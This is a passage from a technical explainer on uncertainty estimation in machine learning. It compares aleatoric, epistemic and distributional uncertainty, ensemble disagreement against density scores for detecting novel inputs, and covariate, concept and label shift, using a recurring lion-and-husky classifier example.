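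The aleatoric column also has a problem, because it is an average over the learner's current beliefs. A learner with an evenly spread belief will report 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty both for a coin flip and for a question whose answer is certain. Wimmer and colleagues add that they think total and epistemic uncertainty should both start at their maximum of 1 bit, but the aleatoric part would then have to start at zero whatever the truth. They suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as, at best, a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

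Their experiments with image classifiers gave some support to this. As the training sets grew, the aleatoric estimate should have risen toward its true value, but it fell in three of four cases. Shrinking the pictures to 3×3 pixels ruined accuracy, but the epistemic estimate stayed low and nearly constant in most of the tests. ICLR Blogposts cites a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested, so plotting both adds little information. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting foreign inputs.

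### Where the two signals fall

Concept ambiguity is epistemic under any of these formulas, as long as the collection includes the contradicting hypotheses and gives them some weight. Once we know whether rule A or rule B is correct, we have no doubt left about the husky in the desert.

Neither term of the split measures novelty, because novelty is a property of inputs and the formula contains only predictions. Rules A and B agree on the infrared photograph of the lion, so its total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are all zero. Adding the tawny rule, with equal weights for all three, raises the mutual information to 0.92 bits without changing the photograph's density.

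So novelty raises mutual information only where the hypotheses happen to disagree on novel inputs. Bayesian methods try to arrange this by choosing priors and approximations that make an ensemble agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that this is hard to guarantee for a network with tens of millions of parameters. When these methods succeed, a high score could come from a husky in a desert or an infrared lion, and the user needs a separate density score to tell which.

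### Proposals for a third category

Malinin and Gales propose giving unfamiliar inputs a category of their own, distributional uncertainty. They describe aleatoric uncertainty as a "known-unknown", where the model recognises a hard case, and distributional uncertainty as an "unknown-unknown", where the model doesn't know the territory. Their formula has three layers:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

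Here, D is the training data, θ denotes the network's parameters, and μ is a set of class probabilities. The term p(y|μ) represents aleatoric uncertainty, p(μ|x,θ) represents distributional uncertainty, and p(θ|D) represents epistemic uncertainty. For each input, an ordinary classifier outputs a single μ, whereas a Prior Network outputs a distribution over μ, specified by one positive number α per class.

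With two classes, α = (100, 100) and α = (1, 1) both predict 0.5 for each class. The first puts nearly all the belief close to 0.5, as for a blurred picture, while the second spreads it evenly from 0 to 1. Mutual information between y and μ is about 0.004 bits for the first and 0.28 bits for the second. This separates them, though 0.28 is low for a state meant to represent total unfamiliarity. Malinin and Gales also use differential entropy, which is highest for the even spread and so avoids the complaint that Wimmer and colleagues later made.

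The network learns this behaviour through training that pushes it toward a narrow distribution around the correct class on familiar inputs and toward the even spread on a set of foreign inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, differential entropy detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network's entropy and 0.837 for mutual information with Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout makes an ensemble out of one network by randomly switching off parts of it.

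Another of their tests shows why the third category is useful. The task was to detect characters from other alphabets after training on handwritten digits. They added heavy noise to the digits in both training and testing, so that even familiar ones were hard to classify. The AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584, because everything now looked uncertain, and that of dropout's mutual information fell from 0.993 to 0.791. Differential entropy stayed at 0.998.

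The method needs foreign examples to train on, but the user seldom knows which foreign inputs will turn up. Malinin and Gales also use a single setting of θ to save computation, which removes the epistemic layer from the version they tested. The network might handle the infrared lion well if its foreign examples included infrared pictures. It could confidently follow rule B on the husky in the desert, and its output would not show that rule A existed.

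Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that epistemic uncertainty should be zero outside the region that the training source covers, because more data from that source can't reduce uncertainty there. They want a separate distributional measure to grow there instead, and they criticize ensemble disagreement for mixing the two. But if we describe pictures by animal and background together, the husky in the desert lies outside the covered region. Their reasoning would then make the doubt about it non-epistemic, even though that doubt comes entirely from not knowing which rule is correct. Their conclusion follows only if "epistemic" means "reducible with more of the same data".

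Two 2026 papers define the third category differently. *Position* (ICML 2026) argues for the categories of domain, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, all represented through the joint distribution p(x, y | D). This factors into the input density p(x | D) and the prediction p(y | x, D), which separates novelty from doubt about the answer. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) instead adds "ontological" uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. A collection that contains only rule B would be inadequate in this sense, and its mutual information would be zero on every husky.

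### Doubt that more training data cannot remove

Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as uncertainty that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a short construction that this definition contradicts the usual measure.

There are two kinds of input, 0 and 1. One hidden fair coin flip, J, sets the label of every input of kind 1. Each input of kind 0 gets its label from its own fair coin flip, independent of J. All the training data are of kind 0, and the learner has to predict the label Y* of an input of kind 1.

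The training labels are equally likely under either value of J, so they carry no information about it. Y* equals J, so the mutual information between them is log 2, or 1 bit, no matter how many training examples there are. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew J would know Y*. But a single labelled input of kind 1 reveals J and brings the mutual information to zero.

All the uncertainty here is epistemic if "epistemic" means the mutual information, but none of it is if "epistemic" means the part that disappears with more training data. Under the second definition, the uncertainty must be aleatoric, even though one observation would remove it.

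The example with Rules A and B is almost the same as Young's construction, with J deciding which rule is correct and huskies in deserts as kind 1. Young's training labels are pure noise, while the lion and husky labels are all certain, but neither set of labels depends on J. Young's query also has zero density under the training inputs, so it is novel and the hypotheses disagree about it. The construction settles a question about reducibility, but it isn't an example of disagreement or low density occurring without the other.

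Noise changes only the numbers. If a kind-1 label matches J with probability 0.9, the mutual information stays at 0.53 bits, the value in the table for hypotheses at 0.9 and 0.1, for any amount of kind-0 data. After k kind-1 labels, it is at most 0.6ᵏ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is under 0.01 bits for ten labels.

Real training sets are rarely this clean, and Young also gives a bound for sets that include a few contested pictures. With the same noise, at least a quarter of the original mutual information remains if the expected number of kind-1 examples is at most about 0.78. For 1,000 photographs, this means that at most about one in 1,280 of the pictures the source produces is a husky in a desert. If the source produces any such pictures, the doubt will eventually disappear, but the rarer they are, the more photographs this takes.

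Young proposes specifying which data one has in mind. An acquisition class is a set of permitted plans for collecting more observations, and uncertainty is reducible or irreducible relative to such a class. This gives three categories. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when we know J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more draws from the training distribution. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, such as the doubt about the husky, goes away only with data from outside that distribution.

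One could object that nobody takes the definition literally, and that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data or other. Young replies that this concedes the point, since it makes reducibility relative to the data, and that working systems rely on the literal version anyway. Researchers validate estimators by showing that epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, and some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. The reply seems fair. It also means the contradiction is between two definitions, and a user can avoid it by always stating the source of the new data. Young claims to have proved the confusion, but not to have been the first to notice it.

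### What one more observation is worth

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces the epistemic uncertainty about Y*. The information that Y* and Z together carry about J is the same in whichever order we count it:

I(J;Y*) + I(J;Z | Y*) = I(J;Z) + I(J;Y* | Z)

Moving terms across gives the reduction:

I(J;Y*) − I(J;Y* | Z) = I(J;Z) − I(J;Z | Y*)

The value of an observation is the information it gives about J, minus the information it would still give about J if we already knew the answer Y*. For rules A and B, the label of another husky in a desert gives 1 bit about which rule is correct, and none once we know Y*, so its value is 1 bit. The label of another lion in a desert has a value of zero.

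The value can be negative, because an observation can raise the mutual information. Suppose J and Y* are separate fair coin tosses, and let Z record whether they match. Before Z is known, J and Y* are independent, so their mutual information is zero. Once Z is known, J determines Y*, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Young proves that if data from the training region carry no information about J, more data from that region can never lower the epistemic term and will often raise it.

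In a simulation of this with smooth random functions, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points increased from 2 to 32. The effect was small, but the term rose at every step. At a query farther from the data, the effect was too small to see.

Young misleadingly describes such observations as harmful. With exact Bayesian updating, extra data cannot on average increase the total uncertainty about Y*. In the coin example, the total is 1 bit both before and after the report, but it changes from entirely aleatoric to entirely epistemic. The learner predicts no worse than before, but knowing J would now be useful.

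### What an ensemble reports instead

These results concern the true mutual information, which requires correct beliefs over hypotheses. In practice, people train an ensemble and apply the formula to its members' predictions. Young shows that the computed value can depend on the training procedure and have little to do with the true mutual information.

Disagreement can vanish when networks train on many separate tasks, each with its own toss of J, and learn to predict kind-1 labels from kind-0 data. The data don't help, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.5, and every network reaches it with enough training. This is the third row of the table, where mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty appears aleatoric. In an experiment with the noisy construction, the mutual information estimated from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats over 30,000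 training steps, while the true value stayed at 0.368. This problem applies more to systems that learn across many tasks, such as those that pick up a new task from examples in their input, than to an ensemble trained once on 1,000 photographs.

For the second kind of system, Young analyses linear models with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and a run ends at one that depends on where it began. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions on an input x is

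α² ‖P_N x‖²

where P_N x is the part of x that the training data leave undetermined. If the correct weights really come from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the true variance is τ²‖P_N x‖², so the ensemble is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)².

The two-weight classifier for lions and huskies is an example of this. For the husky in the desert, the undetermined part has length 1.79, which is the local-ensemble score. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave final scores with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the plausible weights really vary with a standard deviation of 1, the scores should have a standard deviation of 1.79, and the ensemble understates the variance a hundredfold. Starting the weights with a standard deviation of 1 would have given the right answer, but only by luck. With 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, Young's simulations matched the formula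 with a median error of 1.9%.

Under this formula, the ensemble is still somewhat useful because ‖P_N x‖ is zero for the ordinary lion and large for the husky. In this linear setting, the ensemble ranks inputs correctly even when the scale is meaningless.

### A test for whether more of the same data can help

If J leaves no trace in the training region, the epistemic term cannot fall as training data accumulate. A clear fall therefore refutes the assumption. Young's test estimates the term at a small and a large sample size, using m simulated datasets for each, and rejects the assumption if it falls by more than

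2 · log M · √(log(2/α) / (2m))

where M is the number of candidate hypotheses and α is now the accepted rate of false rejections. With two hypotheses, 8,000 datasets at each size and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.021 nats.

Young ran it ten times on each of two problems. In the problem where the training region held no information about J, the term did not change and the test never rejected the null hypothesis. In the other, the training region held some information about J, and the term fell by about 0.036 nats and the test rejected every time.

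A flat result proves little, because a term that falls very slowly also looks flat. The test also requires the exact mutual information for each dataset, which can only be computed from a known list of hypotheses and their probabilities. Users of an ordinary trained network have no such list, and the ensemble estimates they might use instead are the ones Young has shown to be unreliable. Whether weaker evidence is possible for such networks is an open question.

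### What counts as reducible

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), reach a similar conclusion from decision theory and propose replacing the split. They start with a decision and its loss, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives entropy for one loss and variance for another. The reducible part is the average amount by which new data will lower that expected loss. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the method that turns data into predictions and the policy for collecting data.

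That last item serves the same purpose as Young's acquisition class. The main difference is that Young assumes ideal Bayesian updating, whereas Bickford Smith and colleagues allow for whatever training method people actually use. An ideal learner still gives both rules some probability when it classifies the husky. A network that settles on rule B shows no uncertainty about the husky, and training on the label 0 might well make it more uncertain for a while, so its "reducible" uncertainty could be negative.

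Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as an estimate of how far entropy will fall in the long run. For the learner with an evenly spread belief, mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the true probability is 0.9, unlimited labels will lower the learner's entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, a fall of 0.53. If the true probability is 0.5, the entropy won't fall at all. The estimate of 0.28 is an average over every probability the learner considers possible, so it can be far from the actual fall in a particular case. In their simulations with very simple models, the error was large for small samples and shrank as data accumulated. Their proof assumes that the data eventually single out one hypothesis. More examples of lions in deserts will never decide between rules A and B, so the estimate stays at 1 bit while the actual fall is zero. They still find mutual information useful for choosing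 which inputs to label, where the short-run gain matters more.

They also warn that a model's uncertainty does not measure its accuracy, and that measuring accuracy requires a comparison with outside data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds by adding that comparison to the decomposition as a bias term, alongside the uncertainty terms.

The aleatoric part is no more fixed than the epistemic part. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll is random only for a model that leaves out the details of the throw. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty. In the blurred photograph, the uncertainty about the animal is aleatoric if the photograph is all we will ever have, but a sharper picture from a second camera would remove it.

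This is hard to ignore with chatbots, because they can ask for more information. ICLR Blogposts describes a conversation in which the user's question stays the same while the chatbot gathers details. The uncertainty about the right answer may be irreducible given only the words so far, but one follow-up question could remove it without any change to the model or its training data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, whom the post discusses, made the same observation about engineering and concluded that modellers use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. On that view, the uncertainty about the blurred animal becomes epistemic when somebody decides to install the second camera.

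## Cases in which only one warning fires

We calculate a density score without using the hypotheses and mutual information without using input density, so either warning can fire without the other. If we record animal and background separately and compare only rules A and B, four photographs cover the possible combinations.

| | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Lion in desert | Husky in desert |
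| Novel | Lion in desert, infrared | Husky in desert, infrared |

The density warning fires on the bottom row and the disagreement warning on the right-hand column.

The answer can be wrong even in the top-left cell, where neither warning fires. If blurred pictures were common in training, a new one is familiar, and every hypothesis may give it a probability of 0.5. The answer is then a guess, because the uncertainty is aleatoric. The hypotheses can also all agree on a wrong answer. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a one-dimensional problem in which the true curve oscillates very fast in one region, has noisy labels in another, and has few training points in a third. The best detector of foreign inputs flags the region with few points, while the best detector of avoidable error (error beyond that of the best possible predictor) flags inputs where the fitted curve is wrong, including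 some with plenty of training data nearby.

### A regression in which the nearer input is more uncertain

The two signals can even rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Let x₁ be 1 for a lion and −1 for a husky, and let x₂ be 1 for a desert and −1 for snow, so that this time both features have the same size. The training set has 50 lions in deserts, at (1, 1), and 50 huskies in snow, at (−1, −1). Their labels are 1 and −1. The model is

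y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance 1. Before training, the weights have the prior N(0, I), so they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

This example uses Bayesian linear regression, one of 17 methods that Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. The epistemic variance of a prediction at x is xᵀSx, where S is the covariance matrix of the weights after training. We want this variance for two queries, (5, 5) and (1, −1).

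1. The inverse of S starts as the identity matrix, and each training point adds xxᵀ to it. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add a matrix of four ones, so after 100 points S⁻¹ has 101 on the diagonal and 100 elsewhere.
2. Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, S⁻¹ equals 1 + 200 = 201. Along (1, −1)/√2 it equals 1, the same as before training.
3. The query (5, 5) has squared length 50 and lies entirely along the first direction. Its epistemic variance is 50/201, or about 0.25.
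4. The query (1, −1) has squared length 2 and lies entirely along the second direction. Its epistemic variance is 2/1 = 2.

The point (5, 5) is √32 ≈ 5.66 from the nearest training point, while (1, −1) is 2 from both groups. A kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 1 gives (1, −1) about a quarter of the density of a training point and about 2.4 million times the density of (5, 5). Even so, (1, −1) has eight times the epistemic variance of (5, 5).

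This is because all 100 labels measure the same quantity, w₁ + w₂. The answer at (5, 5) is five times that sum, so the training data determine it quite well. The answer at (1, −1), a lion in snow, is w₁ − w₂, which no training label involves. The model predicts 4.98 for the first query, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1.41. With ten times as many pictures of the same two kinds, the first variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 and the second would still be 2, as in Young's construction.

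Distance does matter along the well-measured direction. The epistemic variance is only 0.01 at a training point, and it is 25 times as high at (5, 5). A query at (14.2, 14.2), almost 19 units from the nearest training point, would have the same variance as the lion in snow.

The reversal also depends on measuring novelty by ordinary distance. A Mahalanobis score that treated all 100 points as one cloud would place (1, −1) infinitely far away, because the training inputs do not vary in that direction. For a linear model with a broad prior, xᵀSx is nearly proportional to a squared Mahalanobis distance. Choosing the representation and the hypotheses to match can therefore make the two signals almost the same number.

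If we turn the regression into a classifier by taking the sign of the score, nearly every plausible setting of the weights classifies (5, 5) as 1, while the settings split evenly on (1, −1). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its boundary, however far the input is from the training data. For this to hold, the input must be far from every boundary that the data leave plausible, not just the fitted one. The point (10, 0) is exactly as far from the fitted boundary as (5, 5), but about a quarter of the plausible weight settings assign it to the other class.

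### Disagreement depends on the prior over functions

The variance of 2 at (1, −1) comes entirely from the prior, because the data contain no information about w₁ − w₂. Which query looks more uncertain therefore depends on the prior.

| Assumption before training | Variance at (5, 5) | Variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weights independent | 0.25 | 2 |
| Linear, weights nearly equal | 0.25 | 0.02 |
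| Any smooth function, nearby values similar | 0.96 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the prior variance along (1, −1) is 0.01 instead of 1. A user might choose this after deciding that animal and background should count about equally. The model then confidently predicts about 0 for the lion in snow. The third row drops the assumption that the answer is linear and uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions specified by a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance of the function's values at two inputs. The kernel here is the radial basis function (RBF),

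k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

with length scale ℓ = 3. The order of the queries now follows distance. All three rows use the same 100 labelled points.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) examines this dependence. It uses a thought experiment to argue that a Bayesian network, which keeps a distribution over its weights, need not produce conflicting predictions on unfamiliar inputs, although many researchers had assumed it naturally would. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and they give different answers on every possible input. Data from a small region are enough to settle which is correct, and all epistemic uncertainty then disappears, even arbitrarily far from the data. For our photographs, the two hypotheses could be rule A and its exact opposite. One labelled lion would rule out one of them, leaving no disagreement about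 any later photograph, including infrared ones.

The RBF kernel shows when the usual assumption does hold. After training, the epistemic variance of a Gaussian process at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ(x) depend on the training inputs and on x. For the RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere. The second is a sum of bumps around the training inputs, much like a kernel density estimate. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only near data, so that it is roughly a constant minus p(x). With this prior, high disagreement really does indicate low density, at least in a few dimensions.

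Ordinary networks do not behave this way. A very wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. For ReLU networks, which are very common, the first term varies from place to place, and the kernel does not simply decrease with distance. D'Angelo and Henning trained models on points arranged in two concentric rings. Uncertainty was high in the gap between the rings and in the empty centre with an RBF kernel, but not with ReLU networks. Networks of ordinary width behaved like the infinitely wide ones when the researchers sampled their weights with a slow but accurate method, so crude approximations did not cause this result.

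D'Angelo and Henning argue that trying to fix this by always choosing a prior that spreads out away from the data can make predictions worse. They fitted noisy samples from a sine wave with an RBF prior and with a prior that allowed only periodic functions. The periodic prior gave about half the squared error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029, although the results varied a good deal between runs), and its predictions stayed confident far outside the range of the data. If the user knows that the function is periodic, that confidence is justified, and a model that became uncertain there would not be using that knowledge. Whether disagreement should grow with distance from the data is therefore a modelling choice, and a user who wants a warning about every unfamiliar input may need a separate density score.

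### Novel inputs with familiar features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, criticizes detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. Some of these detectors check whether the classifier's features are unusual, and others check whether its label prediction is uncertain. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution. The paper's experiments show several kinds of failure, only some of which involve novelty without disagreement.

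In one experiment, researchers trained a network to sort pictures of planes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. They then showed it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because the training task had not required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

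A person would easily see that a dog is new in this setting, but it is familiar in the network's representation, so the density warning fails. The result does not show whether several well-fitting hypotheses would agree about dogs, but if they all use these same features, they will mostly treat a dog like a cat. Both warnings could then fail to fire.

A better score could not have helped the detector if the features lack the necessary information. To find out how often that happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both the familiar and the foreign pictures, which no real detector would have. They used its error as an estimate of the error that no feature-based method could avoid. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, this "oracle" could not cleanly separate the familiar classes from photographs of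 new ones. Even with the largest network tested, which had trained on far more data, its AUROC was over 5 points below perfect. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the researchers' description of this error as irreducible is slightly too strong.

Other errors came from features that varied a lot but did not help with detection. When the researchers kept only the directions most useful for a particular foreign dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped detect new object classes made the score worse at detecting textures or photographs of wildlife, so a user can't choose the right directions in advance without knowing what kind of foreign data will appear.

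Designers can make a network less likely to give different inputs the same features. Wizgall and colleagues tried spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It helped preserve distances between inputs in their networks. They used real tables of measurements but generated the answers themselves, so they knew the correct epistemic uncertainty. Spectral normalization raised the rank correlation between estimated and correct uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that use a single network's features. It did not improve ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates come from differences between networks.

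### Uncertain labels and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, although the dataset gives each photograph one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and confirmed that networks were less confident when labeling them than when labeling other familiar pictures. Confidence scores separated the multi-object photographs from foreign pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

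These photographs are familiar, since they come from the same distribution as the training data, and the uncertainty about them is probably mostly aleatoric. If a picture shows two objects and the official label could name either, someone who knew the correct hypothesis would still be unsure which one it names. For the husky in the desert, knowing the correct hypothesis would settle the answer. A single network's confidence cannot separate the two cases, because it is low when all good hypotheses make similarly uncertain predictions and may or may not be low when they disagree.

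The opposite failure occurred with the "Striped" class of a texture dataset. ImageNet has no such class, but networks were about as confident on these pictures as on familiar ones, and every confidence-based score was close to chance at telling the two apart. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently called dogs trucks. Such mistakes were common. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, a detector based on the highest class probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the foreign ones.

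The stripes are probably the paper's best example of a novel input that a network classifies with high confidence. They do not quite establish novelty without disagreement, because ten networks could each assign high confidence to a different class. Evidence of agreement would require several well-fitting networks to assign the same class to the same picture.

Confidence on a novel input isn't always a mistake. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that labels sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the detectors accepted about 95% of pairs from a second dataset, based on image captions. These pairs were made for the same task and have correct answers, so the model may well have been right to be confident, although the researchers count the acceptances as errors. The detectors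 also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, which is more worrying because the three labels were not designed for that task.

### More data, less disagreement

One experiment in the paper measures the effect of epistemic uncertainty directly. The researchers took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer to classify planes, dogs and trucks. They represented the remaining uncertainty about that layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and the model became worse at detecting foreign inputs, until it performed almost the same as a single network with fixed weights.

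The foreign pictures were as foreign as before, but the model had become more certain of how to extrapolate to them, just as the regression did when extra data reduced the variance at (5, 5) from 0.25 to 0.025. Li and colleagues cite this shrinkage to argue against using epistemic uncertainty as a general detector of strange inputs. The shrinkage does not occur at queries like (1, −1).

The paper then tests several repairs. One of them, adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to a confidence score, improved texture detection for some networks but gave no reliable advantage on other foreign data. A user also can't tell from the sum which score was high, and needs to know this to decide whether the camera or the labelling rule is at fault.

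Another fix is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". The researchers tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Switching to a pure density model only partly solves the problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The correct density for familiar inputs falls with distance from 0, so the detector gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be foreign. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a model with its mean moved far to the left would detect the foreign inputs better,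 even though it would fit the familiar ones very badly. It would score inputs as more novel the further right they are, which is the same order that the ratio of the two densities gives. Its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible for this foreign source.

### Where one signal can stand in for the other

There is still a reasonable case for using disagreement to detect novelty. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, says that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is most commonly used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning is that an input from a distribution absent from the training data is the standard example of something the model hasn't learned about. Benchmark results often support this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.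 It found that mutual information separated familiar from foreign inputs most reliably, but cautioned that the result could depend on the kind of foreign input.

Even D'Angelo and Henning's image tests give the practice some support. They trained Gaussian processes to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, then used the epistemic uncertainty to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was at least 0.89 for all eight priors they tried, and 0.995 for the ReLU kernel, which had no theoretical connection to density. The RBF kernels did no better overall. Someone who only needs to keep clothing out of a digit reader could reasonably use disagreement and skip the density model. However, the lowest-uncertainty inputs they found in two-dimensional slices of the ReLU model's input space were pictures that barely resembled digits.

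An experiment by Wizgall and colleagues helps explain when the proxy works. They trained their methods on measurements of white wines, then tested whether epistemic uncertainty could separate red wines from new white ones. Red wines are generally far from white ones in these measurements, so Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.98. Several measures of epistemic uncertainty, including the one from Bayesian linear regression, did equally well. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking by how well they recovered the correct epistemic uncertainty in the main benchmark (Kendall's W was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings).

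Next, the researchers selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The results changed a great deal.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last row shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours could still recognise the red wines easily. They differed from the white wines in their combinations of measurements. Ensemble members disagreed more about these combinations, so the ensemble could still detect the red wines to some extent, while distance almost completely failed to. An AUROC of 0.67 is a weak signal, but it shows that disagreement increased in response to a difference that distance missed, as it should for the husky in the desert.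 The earlier agreement between the rankings also largely disappeared, and the methods that had best recovered the correct epistemic uncertainty in the main benchmark now performed close to chance.

So disagreement can stand in for novelty if the unfamiliar inputs are far from the training data in the features that the hypotheses use, and if the hypotheses are free to differ there. The second condition fails for the two-hypothesis model, for the periodic prior, and for (5, 5) in the linear regression. It can also fail for an ensemble whose members have all learned the same rule. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs, so users have to check empirically that the members respond differently to unfamiliar ones.

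An uncertainty method that does well on one benchmark may not do well at other tasks. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* ranked 14 methods by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs and by how well they identified avoidable errors on familiar ones. For a set of small pictures with about fifty human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar inputs were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. For guessing ages from faces, the corresponding correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A method's rank on one task is therefore only a weak guide to its rank on the other, and how weak depends on the data.

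Density can substitute for disagreement under different conditions, which follow from the earlier bound on how much two good hypotheses can disagree. The hypotheses must have very low error on the whole training distribution, and the detector must record the right combinations of features. Passing a test on a thousand infrared photographs would not show that either condition holds.

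## Covariate shift and concept shift

Density and disagreement are scores for one input at a time. Someone who has run a classifier for a month has a whole set of new inputs, and may know only that accuracy has fallen. To find out why, they have to compare the new set of inputs and labels with the old set.

Suppose the lion and husky classifier is deployed at a new site, where its first 1,000 photographs show 250 lions in deserts, 250 huskies in deserts and 500 huskies in snow. If the labels name the animal, rule A classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly, while rule B misclassifies the 250 huskies in deserts, an error rate of 25%.

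We can factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes, so some inputs become more or less common, while p(y|x), which describes how answers depend on inputs, stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. In label shift, which uses the second factoring, the class frequencies p(y) change, but p(x|y), which describes what each class looks like, stays the same.

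The huskies in deserts are a covariate shift, because such pictures have risen from 0% to 25% of the total while the correct label for each picture has not changed. A concept shift would occur if the client decided that 1 should now mean "husky". The classifier would then get every ordinary photograph wrong, but neither warning would fire, because the pictures are familiar and rules A and B still agree on them.

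Label shift occurs, for example, when another site produces nine pictures of lions in deserts for every picture of a husky in snow. If all the pictures are clear, p(y|x) is unchanged, so this is also a covariate shift. But suppose one picture in ten of each animal is too blurred to identify. A blurred picture was a lion half the time in the training data, and by Bayes' rule it is now a lion 90% of the time. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x) wherever the classes overlap, so covariate shift, concept shift and label shift are not mutually exclusive.

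### Clashing names

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues trace the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The definition they quote from that paper requires only that the input density differ between the observed data and the evaluation data. Later writers added the condition that p(y|x) stays fixed. The term "dataset shift", for any difference between the two joint distributions, comes from the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited in 2009.

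In the same book, Storkey tied each kind of shift to a causal model. Moreno-Torres and colleagues included the causal direction in their definitions. Under these, covariate shift occurs only where the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift, which they call prior probability shift, occurs only where the label determines the inputs, as a disease determines its symptoms. Our photographs fit either causal model, because the animal determines what the camera records and the annotator chooses a digit by looking at the picture.

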